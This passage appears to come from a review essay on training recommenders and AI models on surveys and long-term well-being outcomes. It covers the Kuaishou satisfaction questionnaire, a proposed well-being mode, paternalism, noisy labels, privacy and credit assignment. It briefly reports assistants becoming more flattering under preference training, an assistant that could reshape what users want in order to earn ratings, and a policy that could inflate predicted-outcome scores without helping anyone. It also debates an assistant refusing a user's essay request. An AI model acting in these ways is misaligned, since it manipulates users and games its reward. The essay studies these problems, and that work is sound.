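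There is good evidence that adding survey predictions to the ranking makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Effects on people's lives are much harder to find. Changes in ranking can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but Cunningham and colleagues found that they rarely affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. The benefit may be real but small or slow, or satisfying videos may do little for the people who watch them.

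Two experiments show that a short test can be misleading. Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. If even the effect on usage can change direction, a few weeks may be too short to judge the effect on people.

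*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the ranking system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. To stop billions of other clicks from outweighing these answers, the researchers gave the survey its own set of parameters, then used a form of direct preference optimisation to shift the main ranking towards the survey results.

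In a seven-day test in two parts of the platform, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5%. Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as evidence of lasting value to users, but seven days is too short to establish that, and people can spend longer on a platform without benefiting. The survey can also appear after only seven seconds of a video, so it measures an immediate reaction. The researchers checked the survey by confirming that its answers agreed with users' behaviour. But the survey is useful only where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check provides little evidence about those cases.

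Other platforms use surveys mainly to avoid harm. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained on answers to surveys inside a video feed, including whether users had seen inappropriate content. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to AI answers, training a model to predict satisfaction scores collected for AI-written summaries in search results. Recommender systems have shown so far that a company can train on what people say about items, at very large scale, and still not know whether those people benefit.

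### The case for a well-being mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They would keep ordinary preference training for coding, summaries and other tasks where people can judge success immediately. They are concerned about relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where what people want to hear may not be what would help them.

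Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may be true. Repeating it every few days for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation, even though each reply would earn a good rating. The people we trust with these problems, such as mentors and therapists, are willing to tell us things we don't want to hear.

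In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the assistant should simply do what they ask, think a problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. Anderson and colleagues describe several possible training signals. Those needing the fewest resources are features of single replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out would need more resources. Comparing whole conversations by what followed, for instance by how much people regretted their decisions, would need the most.

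Anderson and colleagues argue that a company could not get the same result by instructing an ordinary assistant to be more candid, because the instructions would keep conflicting with what the model learned in training. They don't test this, and how much of the problem good instructions could solve is an open question.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

An assistant trained for well-being might refuse to write the history student's essay. Critics see this as paternalism, because the company imposes its view of a good life on people who asked for something else. The worry is more serious for an AI system than for a friend, because one company's view could affect millions of people.

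Anderson and colleagues respond that users should choose the mode and be able to overrule the assistant or switch back at any time. They add that when the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, based on goals the user has stated. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want companies to have these audited. They could also point out that ordinary training isn't neutral either, since in *PRISM-X* it made the assistant more flattering although nobody had chosen a flattering mode.

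A reward model could be trained on life-satisfaction questionnaires, which apply the same standard to everyone, or on hindsight ratings, which leave each user to judge whether an answer served them well. But even with hindsight ratings, an assistant could still gradually change what its users want and then earn high ratings for providing it.

Making the mode optional protects people from unwanted guidance but limits the good it can do. The people who most need to hear that they were wrong may be the least likely to choose an assistant that tells them so, and most of the undergraduates Kumar and colleagues asked did not want a coach.

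### Late and scarce labels

Outcomes arrive late and depend on many things besides the answer, so labels based on them are noisy. Suppose immediate ratings identify the better of two answers 75% of the time and later outcomes only 55% of the time. A developer would need about 33 times as many outcome labels as immediate ratings to be equally confident that most of them are right.

Noise is still easier to overcome than a consistent bias. If people tend to rate a flattering answer above a frank one that would do them more good, collecting more ratings only makes a reward model score the flattering answer higher more reliably. With enough noisy but unbiased outcome data, the model would eventually learn to score the frank answer higher.

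Follow-up labels are usually biased, however, because most people ignore surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a news research platform, even though the surveys were short. The people who do reply may differ from those who don't, and someone who gave up on the assistant after bad advice may never see the question.

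A developer can reduce this bias by paying a small random sample of users to take part. Nearly everyone in the UK trial of personal advice returned for the follow-up. A reward model trained on such a sample could then predict outcomes for everyone else, just as YouTube predicts survey answers for users it hasn't surveyed. The predictions might not be accurate, but they would at least be based on people who resemble the developer's users.

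### Privacy

To learn how advice about a divorce or an illness turned out, a company has to ask the user or watch what they do next. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is risky and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. They also point out that companies already collect engagement data and train on it with little outside scrutiny.

BITE shows one way to limit what the company sees. The extension stores the user's browsing history on their own computer. It asks to share the history only when it asks for a second rating, and only for the period between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. A developer who needs only a label could skip the browsing history and ask one question.

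People also care about how a system learns about them. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of different methods on a 100-point scale. Methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings averaged 74, while methods that infer things about them from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Explicit hindsight ratings are closer to the first kind. But the reward model will learn mainly from people who are relaxed about privacy if others don't take part.

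### Tracing an outcome to one answer

Even with complete and honest follow-up, it can be impossible to tell which answer made a difference. A person who feels better after three months may have had hundreds of conversations with an assistant and also started a new job. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty with customer surveys, where one rating covers all of a customer's dealings with a company.

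Random assignment can solve this in principle, but measuring the effect of a single answer would take too many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups. An effect of 0.1, about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, would require about 1,600 people per group. If 100 answers contributed equally to that effect, detecting the contribution of one would require about 16 million people per group.

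One way to divide credit among an assistant's replies is to have a model estimate, after each reply, how well things will turn out for the user. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.5 after the first reply and falls to 0.4 after the second. The first reply gets a reward of 0.2 and the second gets -0.1. These rewards add up to the overall change, so the assistant can't gain by raising the estimate and lowering it again. Anderson and colleagues note that someone still has to decide which outcome the model should predict. The estimates also have to be accurate, and a policy trained on them could learn to raise the estimate without improving the outcome.

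Comparing versions of an assistant is more practical than comparing answers. Recommender platforms run experiments lasting six to twelve months, but a ranking can have hundreds of adjustable parts, and Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find the settings that best keep users in the long run. A developer would learn more by changing one habit of the assistant at a time. The Turkish mathematics experiment came close to this. It took nearly a thousand students to support one rule that a reward model could learn, which is to prefer hints to full solutions when a student is practising for an exam.
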